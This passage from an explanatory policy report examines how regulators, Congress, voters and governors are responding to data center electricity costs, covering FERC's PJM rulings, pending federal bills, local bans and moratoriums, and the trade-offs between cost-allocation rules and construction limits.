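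FERC largely upheld this approach in June 2026 and settled many of the terms, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) explains. FERC also confirmed that PJM's rules for subtracting on-site generation from a customer's demand were unjust. Under such rules, a 1,000 MW campus with a 900 MW plant could pay for only 100 MW of transmission. In November, PJM proposed capping this subtraction at 50 MW.

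Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the June decision but worried that data centers using little or no transmission service might leave other customers to cover the cost of the grid. FERC postponed a decision on an extra "grid reliance" charge until it had seen how the new services worked. The delay is reasonable if these data centers stay within their limits, but if they regularly depend on the wider grid to keep their plants and servers stable, other customers will be paying for a benefit the data centers receive.

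### Bills in Congress

Congress could close many of these gaps, because it decides what FERC may regulate. Members of both parties have introduced bills that range from charging data centers for grid costs to keeping them off the grid.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the People Act | Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat | Direct regulators to make data centers cover the grid costs they cause |
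| GRID Act | Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Make new data centers use power sources separate from the grid, and give existing ones ten years to switch |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat | Stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards |

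Van Hollen's approach is closest to the Compact, but it would also apply to companies that have promised nothing. The GRID Act would go further, because a data center that never uses the grid can't shift grid costs onto anyone. But such a data center also wouldn't help pay for existing lines and plants. In the first section's example with no new plants, households would miss out on savings of $45 million a year. Off-grid data centers would still compete with utilities for gas and turbines.

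None of the three bills has become law, and any still pending when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses, which should help bills that charge data centers more, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

A law based on the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge therefore seems the most likely to pass. The president already supports its terms, and the largest AI companies have signed it. The law would require developers to pay for new power plants, which the Compact does not clearly promise. A national moratorium is much less likely to pass.

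### Bans, moratoriums and pauses

Many communities have chosen to limit data center construction instead of waiting for better electricity rates. On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeating 13 that would have helped or supported them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia).

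| Type of measure approved | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Financial guarantees | 1 |

Eleven of the 17 full or partial bans were in Ohio. Adams County, which borders the county where OpenAI will rent its largest campus, approved both zoning measures. In Grove City, near Columbus, projects now need voter approval if they would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

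*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The votes are a poor measure of national opinion because such questions reach the ballot mainly where people are already fighting over a project. But the results were very consistent, and voters had also favored limits in all six local contests earlier in the year.

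Only the measure in Perry, Ohio, was about financial guarantees, and those protect the community when a developer seeks certain tax breaks. They don't pay the utility if a campus closes. This is partly because a town that worries about electricity bills can refuse a building permit but usually can't change the electricity rate.

Governors can act on a larger scale. Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers in August and ordered ERCOT to audit the projects waiting for one. About 300 of those projects were data centers of at least 75 MW. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10, but said its first round of connection studies would miss its April 9, 2027 deadline. The pause also delayed 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that needed only final approval. Together, they would eventually draw 6.6 GW. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has also issued a moratorium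 order.

### Cost rules or limits on construction?

Supporters of limits can point out that even good cost rules usually arrive too late for some projects. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals and to give companies time to finish nearly complete ones. Most of AEP Ohio's contracted data center demand is exempt from its new tariff because the contracts are older. A pause stops companies from rushing to sign contracts before stricter rules begin.

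A limit also avoids costs that regulators can't easily assign. If a 2,000 MW campus doesn't connect, nobody has to calculate how much it would have raised the capacity price or decide who should compensate whom. That is an advantage in PJM, which already has too few power plants.

A town's ban often only moves the data center campus elsewhere. If the developer goes to the next county in the PJM region, residents of the town that refused it pay much the same capacity price in their electricity bills as if they had accepted it, and they get none of the tax revenue. They do avoid the noise and the strain on local water, which may be reason enough for a ban. A pause across Texas can do more to protect bills, because ERCOT's market lies entirely within the state.

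Stopping data center construction can raise bills if a utility has already ordered power plants to serve the data centers. If Georgia adopted the moratorium that Senator Raphael Warnock wants, Georgia Power might have to finish some of its new plants without the customers who were supposed to pay for them. The utility's guarantees through 2031 would cover part of the loss, but the plants will take decades to pay off.

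Cost rules avoid that problem and keep the savings that a new customer can bring to a grid with spare capacity. But they depend on regulators to calculate costs correctly and on utilities to collect the money. Developers can also move to a state with cheaper terms. A federal minimum would reduce the incentive to move, although the right minimum for a campus in Georgia would differ from the one for a campus in PJM.

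A pause and cost rules can work together if the pause lasts until the rules are ready. That happened in central Ohio, where AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center contracts 28 months before the commission decided on a tariff. The three moratoriums that Maine voters approved are each six months long, which may be enough time to write a zoning rule but probably not to change how a utility divides its costs.
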